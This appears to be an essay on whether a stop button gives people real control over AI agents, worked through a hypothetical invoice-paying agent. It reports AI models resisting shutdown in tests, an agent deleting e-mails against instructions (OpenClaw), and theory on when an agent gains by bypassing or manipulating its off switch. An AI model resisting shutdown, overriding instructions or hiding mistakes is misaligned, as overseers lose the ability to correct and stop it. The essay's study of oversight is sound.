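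Suppose the invoice agent plans to pay a new supplier. With probability 0.8 the supplier is genuine and the payment is worth +10 to the company. With probability 0.2 the supplier is a fraudster and the payment is worth -20. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the supplier is genuine or not, the agent's options compare as follows:

- Paying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 20 = 4.
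- Waiting for a faultless human is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she lets the good payment through and blocks the bad one.
- Waiting for a human who errs is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 - *e*) - 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 - 12*e*.

The faultless veto adds 4, the expected loss from fraud that it prevents. With a fallible human, waiting is better than paying at once if 8 - 12*e* is more than 4, so *e* must be below 1/3. If she is wrong more often than that, the agent serves the company better by bypassing her.

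Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human always chooses correctly, the agent never loses by waiting for her decision, and it gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. Waiting gives the agent free information, which can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off. Waiting helps only because the agent learns something about the plan from the human's choice. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 4, or 2, and the agent would do better to pay at once.

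The result also depends on the agent being unsure. If the agent put the probability of fraud at 0.01 instead of 0.2, paying at once would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9 - 10.1*e*, so waiting would be better only if the human erred less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the agent were certain that the supplier was genuine, any risk of human error would be a reason to bypass her. This seems to me the main weakness of relying on uncertainty, because people most need to stop an agent when it is certain and wrong.

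Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. An adult is a better judge and tends to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, a tendency included in their model of a fallible human. In one version of the supplier example, the human might wrongly block the good payment 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the worse, fraudulent one only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 5.4, still more than 4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

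An invoice agent built on a language model probably doesn't calculate anything like this, so the game describes incentives and does not predict behaviour. It is still useful in practice because it shows that the agent has a reason to wait for an overseer who can tell a real supplier from a false one, but not for one who presses the button at random.

### Other results on shutdown

Some AI systems learn by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour according to a reward signal. Perez reports that Orseau and Armstrong found that frequent interruptions may teach such a system to avoid them or to bring them about. They also found that designers can make only certain learning methods safe from this effect. If a company retrained its invoice agent on how many invoices it had paid each day, days with a stop would earn less reward, and the agent might learn to avoid whatever had led to the stop.

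Thornley reached a more general result, restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Most of the assumptions require the agent to be consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way. Perez notes a trade-off in Thornley's work, which is that the patience and discrimination that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

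The theorem applies where the agent can affect the button, and much depends on what the agent would have to give up to interfere. It therefore does not show that shutdown is hopeless. A designer can restrict the agent's access to the button as well as shape its preferences.

Another approach is to rank obedience above everything else. A finite penalty for ignoring a stop command is not enough, because a penalty of 1,000 won't deter an agent from a task worth 1,001. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving the command lexical priority, so that the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command and considers the task's value only to break ties. Perez points out that this solution still depends on surroundings that can cope with the halt, so even a perfectly obedient invoice agent would need someone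 to deal with its queue.

### Keep the stop out of the agent's reach

Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Perez warns that these tests use artificial dilemmas, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use. In a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least frequent forms of misalignment, at about 16 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for doing as little work as possible. The shutdown figure is far below the rates in the artificial dilemmas, but still too high for a company to rely on its agent to let itself be stopped.

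The bank can refuse the key whatever the model writes, so the inspector should check whether the agent or its helpers can obtain a new key, change the timetable of scheduled jobs, alter the button's settings or delete the logs. The company should remove any of these permissions and then repeat the test with the 12 one-euro transfers.

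## Check whether a person could use the stop in time

Suppose the company has repaired its stop button, so that one press also ends the helper agents, holds the queued transfers and cancels the bank key. Nobody can recall an instant transfer, so the button's value still depends on how soon somebody presses it after a fault begins.

### The time condition

A stop protects against a harm only if the following holds:

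time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to halt < time until the harm cannot be undone

Both sides are measured from the moment the fault begins. Noticing means seeing that something is wrong, and understanding means working out what. Deciding includes asking for permission if the person needs it. Acting includes walking to the control and pressing it. Halting is the time the system takes to reach a safe state.

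The condition can never hold for the first wrong payment, because the right-hand side is practically zero. The employee can only limit how many wrong payments follow, so the company has to say how much it could bear to lose. The agent pays 2,000 euros every 1.5 minutes on average. If the company could bear to lose 10,000 euros, or five payments, the employee would have 7.5 minutes to stop the agent.

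### How many payments go out first

The employee checks each agent every 10 minutes and needs 1.5 minutes to understand a fault and press the button. A fault may begin at any moment between two checks, so the next check is on average 5 minutes away. If every check catches the fault, the mean delay is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 minutes. In that time the agent makes about four wrong payments, worth roughly 8,700 euros.

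People miss things, though. If each look catches the fault with probability *p*, the employee needs 1/*p* looks on average, and every look after the first adds 10 minutes:

mean delay = 5 + 10 × (1/*p* - 1) + 1.5 minutes

With *p* = 1/2 the mean delay is 16.5 minutes, which means 11 wrong payments and 22,000 euros.

These figures assume that the fault begins while the employee is on duty, that every payment after it is wrong and of average size, that the button works instantly, and that missing the fault once makes a second miss no more likely. The last assumption favors the company, because someone who has accepted a forged account number once will probably accept it again. The assumption that every payment is wrong counts against the company, but a fault that affected only one payment in twenty would be harder to see, so *p* would be lower. With six agents to check every 10 minutes, the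 employee has at most 100 seconds for each, barely more than the 90 it takes to deal with one fault.

Averages also don't show how bad a single fault can be. To stay within the 7.5-minute limit, the employee has to notice the fault within 6 minutes of its start. That happens 60 per cent of the time if every look succeeds and 30 per cent if half of them do. With *p* = 1/2, the employee misses the fault four times in a row in one case out of sixteen, and the agent then makes at least 27 wrong payments. A fault that began just after the employee left at five would go unseen until nine the next morning and cost 320,000 euros.

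### A safety driver who looked up too late

The value of *p* depends on how well people watch a machine that usually works. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel and could have taken over at any moment, so the car was not autonomous by a test based on the ability to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

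| Time | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before impact | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds before | Radar detects Herzberg; the software takes her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
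| 0.2 seconds before | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | The driver's steering disengages the software | Takes the wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | Travels at 37 mph | Brakes |

About nineteen minutes before the crash, the car had alerted the same driver that its software was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That is only one reaction by one person, but the alert before the crash left her just 0.2 seconds. Only someone already watching the road could have intervened. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

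Uber relied on that attention. It had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference, and it suppressed hard braking by its own software because of false alarms. The driver was supposed to compensate for both. But she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a video throughout. The investigators call prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that has been reliable. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

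Chesterman writes that a backup driver satisfies the "legal fiction" that the car has a driver, but that people are unlikely to stay attentive for long with their hands off the wheel. Several carmakers therefore planned to skip the level of automation at which the driver may look away but must take over on request. The invoice agent's employee is in a worse position than the safety driver in one respect, because the job involves looking away for ten minutes at a time.

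### Noticing is only the beginning

People can notice a fault quickly and still take most of the available time to understand it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than 460 million dollars. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, 97 internal e-mails mentioned the error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had gone wrong, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it worked correctly.

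Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, asks whether people are any better at judging a machine's individual decisions. He examined 41 policy documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. He then compared what these documents expect of people with the results of experiments and field studies. The vast majority of this research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the documents expect.

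One difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which leads people to overlook problems it has not flagged and follow its advice despite contrary evidence. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduce the bias but do not remove it. Explanations can make it worse, because they may increase trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. For example, if an invoice agent noted "bank details updated at the supplier's request" beside a fraudulent payment, the note might reassure the employee when it should alarm them.

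People also override machines at the wrong moments. Green cites American judges who often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's suggestion can also help. Green's review covers officials who weigh an algorithm's prediction, which is subtler than spotting that an agent has paid the same supplier nine times. The company shouldn't assume that *p* is close to 1, though this evidence doesn't show that nobody can use a stop button.

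It could instead measure *p* by planting false invoices at random moments, with the payments routed to the company's own account, and recording how many looks the employee needs to catch each one. Green similarly thinks governments should have to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

### The same button, pressed and not pressed

The escalator death at Davis station shows how long people can take to decide to act. Riders passed the trapped man for more than twenty minutes, though some plainly noticed him. According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes.

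On 31 July 2026, a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at the same station. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that a fellow rider pressed the stop and that she escaped with a hand injury. The broadcaster WHDH (2026) reports that this rider was just ahead of her. In Washington, a station manager shut down an escalator about 57 seconds after a passenger with a cart fell backwards on it, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

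These cases differ in too many ways to prove what caused the different outcomes. The woman fell near someone who reacted at once, and the Washington passenger had a manager whose job included responding. The July rider may also have heard about the earlier death. Still, the buttons at Davis station were equally easy to press in February and July, so nobody could have predicted either outcome by inspecting the equipment. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, which suggests the inaction in February was unusual.

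### When the working control is in another room

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw, which Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, had connected to her e-mail, began deleting messages without asking, although she had told it to ask before acting. She noticed the fault, understood it and wanted to stop it, but could not do so from where she was. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens the record of earlier conversation to fit the model's input limit.

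Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, without effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post reproduced by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She ran to the small computer running the agent and ended its processes there. It is less clear whether the agent deleted any e-mails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that it deleted hundreds, whereas the AI Incident Database says it attempted to delete them. Both rely on Yue's own account.

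Her messages could stop the agent only if it acted on them. Ending the processes did not depend on the agent's response, but she had to run through the house first. A company should therefore measure the time needed to stop an agent from wherever the employee is likely to be when a fault appears. If the only dependable control is on an office computer and the person on call lives half an hour away, the invoice agent will have made 20 more payments by the time they arrive.

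### How often people interrupt coding agents

Most evidence on how people supervise AI agents day to day comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default the user has to approve each action, but a user can turn on automatic approval. New users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

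Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

A user could approve fewer commands and interrupt more often while supervising as much as before. Someone who reviews each command can refuse a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once commands run automatically, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent. Anthropic adds that experienced users may have a better sense of when to step in, or may take on harder tasks that need more correction.

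Few of these interruptions seem to be emergency stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The user doesn't have to notice a problem if the agent asks about it, but the agent must first detect its own uncertainty.

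Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. That is sensible for software, where people can test the result and usually reverse a mistake. Only 0.8 per cent of agent actions in a wider sample of use by Anthropic's customers appeared irreversible, but every payment by the invoice agent belongs in that group. The figures also come from one company's products, and the company used its own model to classify what happened. They show how often users stepped in, but not how many harmful actions users overlooked.

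Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

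An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used the result to justify making the check the default instead of manual approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he notes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still get through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

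If the invoice employee caught a fault in only 13.6 per cent of looks at the dashboard, the formula would give a mean delay of 70 minutes and a loss of about 93,000 euros. This is only an illustration, because reading a dashboard is a different task from approving commands. But the low rate suggests that asking the employee to approve every payment would be a poor remedy, since six agents make 240 payments an hour and the employee would get a prompt every 15 seconds.

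People seem to consider larger and rarer questions more carefully. The same users who refused 3 per cent of permission prompts rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The company might do better to ask the employee about a new supplier or a changed bank account than about every transfer.

People are also prompted to check on the agent less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default. The system returns to manual approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A person who has stopped paying attention may then have to make decisions in the sessions where the agent has caused the most trouble.

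### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it. The idea is close to the "liability sponge" that Elish described with Hwang, but it draws attention to who is protected.

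Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that facial recognition had not failed. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he objects that blaming them hides the choices of more powerful people.

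The Uber crash fits the idea only in part. The safety driver had real control of the car, and she gave it up to watch a video on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one less than five months before the crash. A second person in the car might have noticed that the driver was looking at her phone.

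The time condition offers a rough way to divide responsibility. If each check has a 50% chance of catching the fault, the invoice agent's mean loss is 22,000 euros. Even if the employee never missed the fault, the mean loss would be about 8,700 euros, because the company chose instant transfers and a check every 10 minutes. It would be unfair to blame the employee for that part. The remaining 13,300 euros come from missed checks, but the company is responsible for some of those too if it gave one person six agents to watch and a confusing screen.

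### Give the employee more time

Engineers can reply that these failures come from bad arrangements, and that better ones would make human intervention workable. The company can shorten the time a person needs to intervene, lengthen the time available, or limit the damage in the meantime. Uber did some of this after the crash by keeping the Volvo's emergency braking active and ending the suppression of braking. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

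For payments, the most useful change is probably a delay before each transfer becomes final. Suppose the bank holds each transfer for 30 minutes, and the stop also cancels everything on hold. If every look catches the fault, the stop comes at most 11.5 minutes after the first wrong payment. The bank is still holding that payment, so the company loses nothing.

If each look catches the fault half the time, the mean delay of 16.5 minutes is also within the hold, but the average is misleading because some money is still lost in about one case out of seven. In one case out of eight, the employee misses the fault at three or more looks in a row, and the delay then exceeds the hold by 16.5 minutes on average. In a few other cases, a long wait before the first look and two misses also push the delay past the hold. The mean loss is about 1.4 payments, or 2,800 euros.

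The table compares the hold with two other changes.

| Arrangement | Mean delay before the stop | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every look catches the fault | 6.5 minutes | 8,700 euros |
| Each look catches it half the time | 16.5 minutes | 22,000 euros |
| The same, but the agent makes 10 payments an hour | 16.5 minutes | 5,500 euros |
| The same, but the bank holds payments for 30 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 2,800 euros |
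| An immediate alert, and an employee who responds at once | 1.5 minutes | 2,000 euros |

Slowing all of the agent's payments is the crudest option, because it would cut them from 480 a day to 120. The company could instead slow only unusual payments.

The alert looks best, but its figure holds only if it detects every fault and the employee is free to respond. If most alerts are false, employees will soon treat them the way they treat permission prompts. The alert would work better if it sounded rarely, such as only when a supplier's account number had changed within the past day.

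A spending limit works even if nobody is watching. If the bank refused to send more than 6,000 euros an hour to accounts the company had never paid before, a fraudster with a new account would get no more than that in the first hour. The limit wouldn't stop the agent from paying a familiar supplier twice, so the company would need a separate check for duplicates.

Holding payments has drawbacks. Suppliers wait half an hour longer, and when the employee presses the button, someone may have to sort through up to 20 held transfers, some of them correct. The hold also depends on the employee catching the problem. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 per cent, it would reduce the mean loss only from 93,000 to about 60,000 euros. A half-hour hold achieves little at five past five in the afternoon, when nobody will look at the dashboard for almost sixteen hours. The bank would have to hold evening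 payments until the employee had checked them the next morning, or the company could switch the agent off at five.

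## Ask what control requires besides a stop

An employee who caught every fault in time would still decide very little about the company's payments, because the agent would choose whom to pay, how much and in what order. The employee could only choose whether to stop it. It is fairly easy to show that someone can have a working stop without controlling the system, but harder to show that someone can control a system that nobody can stop.

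### What a stop cannot choose

Suppose the agent has 40 correct invoices of 2,000 euros each, but the account holds only 60,000 euros. The agent can pay 30 of them, and there are about 848 million ways to choose which 30. The employee would rather pay the smallest suppliers first, because they are least able to wait, but the agent starts with the oldest invoices. With only a stop, the employee can choose among 31 outcomes, from no payments to all 30, and in each one the agent pays the oldest invoices first. To get any other outcome, the employee would have to redirect the agent or override its choices.

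The employee could steer an agent with a stop if the agent showed its whole list before paying and drew up a new one after each restart. They could stop and restart it until a suitable list appeared. If one list in 20 were suitable, this would take 20 lists on average. The invoice agent shows no list and pays at once, so the employee can't steer it this way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give other reasons why a person in the loop may lack control. The person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not those that matter most morally. The invoice button, for example, does not affect the company's decision to use instant transfers, which largely determines how much a fault costs. The person may also have too little information or choice, as when someone presses a button by reflex because a light has come on, or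 may not understand what the machine can do.

### An intervener who never acts

On a day when the employee never presses the stop button, the agent makes 320 payments between nine and five. A well-known thought experiment suggests that the employee does not control those payments just by choosing not to stop them.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argues against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines that Black wants Jones to do something and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will force him to comply with a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt concludes that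 he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in what Jones did.

Frankfurt was writing about Jones's responsibility, but his reasoning also applies to an unused stop button. If nobody presses the button, the payments at noon result from the company's goal and the agent's reading of the invoices, just like those at six in the evening, when nobody is watching. The employee's ability to prevent the noon payments does not mean that the employee decided to make them.

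Black may still have some control in this example. He secured the outcome without producing it, because he would have got his way whatever Jones had been inclined to do. But Black is much better equipped than the employee. He sees a decision coming, acts before it is made and can replace it with his own. The employee learns of payments afterwards and can only end the run.

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) uses a distinction between two kinds of control that Fischer developed further with Mark Ravizza. A driver who steers a car to the right has guidance control of its movement, and also has regulative control if he could have steered it elsewhere. Drivers usually have both, but a learner in a driving-school car with dual controls may have only guidance control. Suppose she steers to the right, and the instructor, who wants to go right, would have forced the car that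 way if she had tried anything else. She guides the car even though she could not have made it go anywhere else, and the instructor does not guide it unless he intervenes.

For Fischer, guidance control also requires that the action come from the person's own process and that this process respond to reasons. It must recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern, and at least some reason to act differently would have to change its result. An employee who never touches the stop button contributes no such process to the choice of payments. The employee has a small amount of regulative control, like a driving instructor who has only a second brake pedal.

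Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's example. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, argues that it requires a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid, and that this is inconsistent with what it means to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes other replies, including that these cases are too strange to tell us much about ordinary responsibility and that Jones could have done otherwise after all. These objections are weaker against the point about stop buttons. A stop doesn't make the agent perform any action, and we can see that an unused button does not explain a payment without deciding whether Jones was free.

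The employee can still be responsible for failing to press the button. Fischer discusses a man who sees a child struggling in the water and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds him responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. An employee might notice 12 fraudulent transfers in the queue and ignore them, not knowing that the original button doesn't hold the queue. The employee would be to blame for not trying to stop them, but the loss of 24,000 euros would be the fault of whoever should have tested the button.

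### Responding to reasons, and someone who understands

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on guidance control and set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), that person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

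Neither condition includes the power to stop the machine. Engineers usually think of control as a causal connection between a controller and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that the account with these two conditions instead relies mainly on whether the machine's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and goals.

The company could test tracking by giving the agent pairs of invoices that differ in one respect. If one delivery note shows that the goods arrived broken, the agent should hold that payment and pay the other invoice. If only the colour of the logo differs, it should treat both invoices alike. This test would show what the agent responds to, which the company can't learn by pressing the stop button.

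An agent can respond well to immediate intentions and badly to longer-term aims. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes this distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who call the immediate reasons proximal and the longer-term ones distal. The invoice agent might pay every supplier on the day requested and leave too little money for wages at the end of the month. Each payment would look correct on the dashboard, so no single payment would give the employee a reason to press the button.

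According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the original account also leaves open whose reasons should count, though it requires that they be human. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an argument that the system must respond to good reasons, not just to whatever moves the person it works for. If an accountant told the agent to approve his cousin's inflated invoices and it obeyed, it would be doing what he wanted but would not be under meaningful control in this sense.

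Tracing is a separate requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), deny that there is meaningful control over systems that no person understands and endorses, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". The invoice company may fail this requirement without noticing. Only the employee knows the suppliers and only the IT staff know the software, so there may be nobody who understands how the agent decides that an invoice is genuine.

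A system can have a stop that works perfectly and still fail both conditions. Suppose that after a model update, the agent starts by paying the invoice with the most urgent language. It no longer responds to what the company owes, and nobody knows why it behaves this way. The repaired button works and the employee is at the dashboard, so the agent is not autonomous under the ability-to-intervene test, but it is not under meaningful human control either.

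### Control over a system that nobody can stop

An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for anyone to stop it. Its engineers decided which impacts should trigger it and understand how it can fail, and the manufacturer is responsible for it. It could therefore meet both conditions even though nobody can interrupt it. Flight envelope protection that pilots cannot switch off could meet them too.

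This falls slightly short of a proof, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions but don't claim that they are sufficient. A system could meet both and still lack something that control requires, which might be a stop. That seems implausible for the airbag, since a stop that no human could use in time would add nothing.

A harder case is a version of the invoice agent that runs all day and that nobody can stop or override before eight in the evening. The finance director has confirmed every supplier's account number, set the payment limits, studied how the agent makes mistakes and accepted responsibility for it. At noon the police call and tell her that one of the suppliers is a front for fraud. She now has a new reason to stop paying that supplier, and if the agent can't take it into account, it no longer tracks her reasons.

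If the agent reread the list of approved suppliers before each payment, she could delete the name without needing a stop or an override. She would still be intervening, because the deletion would redirect the agent while it runs. Control therefore does not strictly require interruptibility, but a system that runs long enough for people's reasons to change needs some way to take in the new reasons. The airbag does not need one because it finishes before anyone could change their mind.

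Even where the definition of control doesn't require a stop, the company has a practical reason to keep one. It can only estimate how well its agent tracks the relevant reasons, since no set of test invoices covers every case. A stop limits the damage if the estimate is wrong.

### Whether anyone holds a mandate

Who may tell an agent what to do is a separate question. Ferreira (2026) uses it to classify agents in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments. He calls an agent "delegated" if a mandate governs it and autonomous if none does. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. It covers the agent's goals, the scope and duration of its authority, the acceptable risk and any constraints. The principal must have created the record by an act of authorisation and must be able to revoke it.

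The power to shut an agent down belongs to its owner, who keeps it running. This power is not a mandate, and the owner may be someone other than the principal. For example, a software vendor might be able to switch off an agent that works under a customer's mandate. But an owner who records goals for the agent and keeps the authority to revoke or override them is also its principal. Ferreira therefore classes a so-called autonomous car as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

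On this account the invoice agent is delegated for all twelve hours of its day, with or without the button, because the company gave it its task and can withdraw that task. Suppose the company gave another agent a bank account and the goal of making money, gave up all authority over how it pursued that goal, and kept only the power to switch off its server. That agent would be autonomous, even if the stop worked perfectly.

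A mandate also provides a standard for judging the agent's actions while it runs. Ferreira defines agency loss as the value of the best permitted action minus the value of the action the agent chose, both judged by the mandate. Suppose the mandate requires the agent to take early-payment discounts, and a supplier offers 2 per cent off a 2,000-euro invoice. If the agent pays too late for the discount, the loss is 40 euros. Stopping the agent afterwards would not recover the money, and stopping it before the deadline would also have lost the discount.

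Ferreira treats actions outside the agent's authority separately, as violations. The agent can't give its helpers more authority than it has, so a helper exceeds the mandate if it approves new suppliers when the main agent may not. The words "pay immediately" on an invoice are only evidence, perhaps of fraud, because the sender has no authority to instruct the agent.

This account falls short as a measure of control because a mandate settles what the agent is entitled to do, and the agent may do something else. If the company revoked the mandate at noon but forgot to cancel the bank key, the agent might keep making payments until eight. By Ferreira's definition, it would have become autonomous at noon, although its behaviour had not changed. The classification is useful for identifying who is answerable for the agent, but not for determining whether anyone can make it obey. Ferreira accepts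 this distinction. He wants evaluators to assess compliance with the mandate separately, and he requires every agent to have an identifiable owner with effective power to shut it down.

### Why an unused power still matters

Political philosophy offers a serious defence of the idea behind the ability-to-intervene test. On Philip Pettit's account, people are unfree if someone else has an unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that person ever uses it. A slave whose kind master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that runs only as long as an employee allows it is not independent, even if the employee never stops it.

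Pettit writes about the freedom of people, and software probably has no freedom to lose. But his account explains why someone might define autonomy by what others could do to a system rather than by what they do. An aircraft that no pilot can control is independent in a way that one whose pilot can intervene is not, even if the pilot rarely does.

The slave example also shows a limit of Frankfurt's example. Black stays hidden, so his presence alone can't influence Jones. A slave knows about the master and may try to guess his wishes or avoid his displeasure. An unused power can therefore shape behaviour if whoever is subject to it anticipates its use. An AI agent that had learned what leads to a stop might make payments more carefully, and the button would then partly explain its payments after all. But the agent might also learn to hide its mistakes, so this influence would not necessarily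 give the company more control.

Even so, the master's power doesn't mean that he decides everything the slave does. An absentee owner might not know what his estate grows, although everyone on it depends on his permission. Pettit's argument supports the claim that an agent is less independent if someone can stop it, but it doesn't show that this person controls what the agent does. The invoice agent can depend on the employee's permission even if the employee chooses none of its payments.

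### Direct, modify and shut down

The EU's voluntary code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models describes loss of control in terms of people's abilities to direct, modify and shut down a model. A company that could only shut its model down would therefore lack the other two abilities.

How much weight the code gives to the stop depends on whether losing one of the three abilities is enough to count as losing control. If it is, a model that nobody could shut down would be out of control even if it responded perfectly to human reasons, so the code would conflict with an account based only on tracking and tracing. If people must lose all three, being able to stop a model would be enough to keep it under control, which seems too generous. The stricter reading makes more sense for powerful models, because nobody can fully verify how they will behave.

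The code is about models and does not govern the invoice company, but the three abilities it names make a useful checklist. The company can direct the agent by changing its goal or its list of suppliers. The IT staff can modify the program, and the model's supplier can modify the model. The employee can shut the agent down while at the dashboard. Nobody has all three abilities, so each party could reasonably believe someone else is in control.

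### Separate autonomy from control

Some official definitions of autonomy don't distinguish between not needing outside control and not being subject to it. Totaro (2023), in *Machine or Robot?*, quotes a 2017 European Parliament resolution that defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", which could mean either. Totaro also quotes a clearer definition, published by NATO, of a system that decides "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present".

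The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* describes autonomy as a relation between a system and its operator. One way to measure it is by how much detail the operator's instructions need. An aircraft that needs only to be told to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane is highly autonomous, but the pilot still controls where it goes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise argue that people can and should combine high autonomy with human control.

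The table applies each account to the invoice agent with its repaired button, and shows whether the result concerns autonomy or control.

| Account | Concerns | Result for the invoice agent | Effect of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance control (Fischer) | Control | The employee guides none of the 480 payments | None while nobody presses it |
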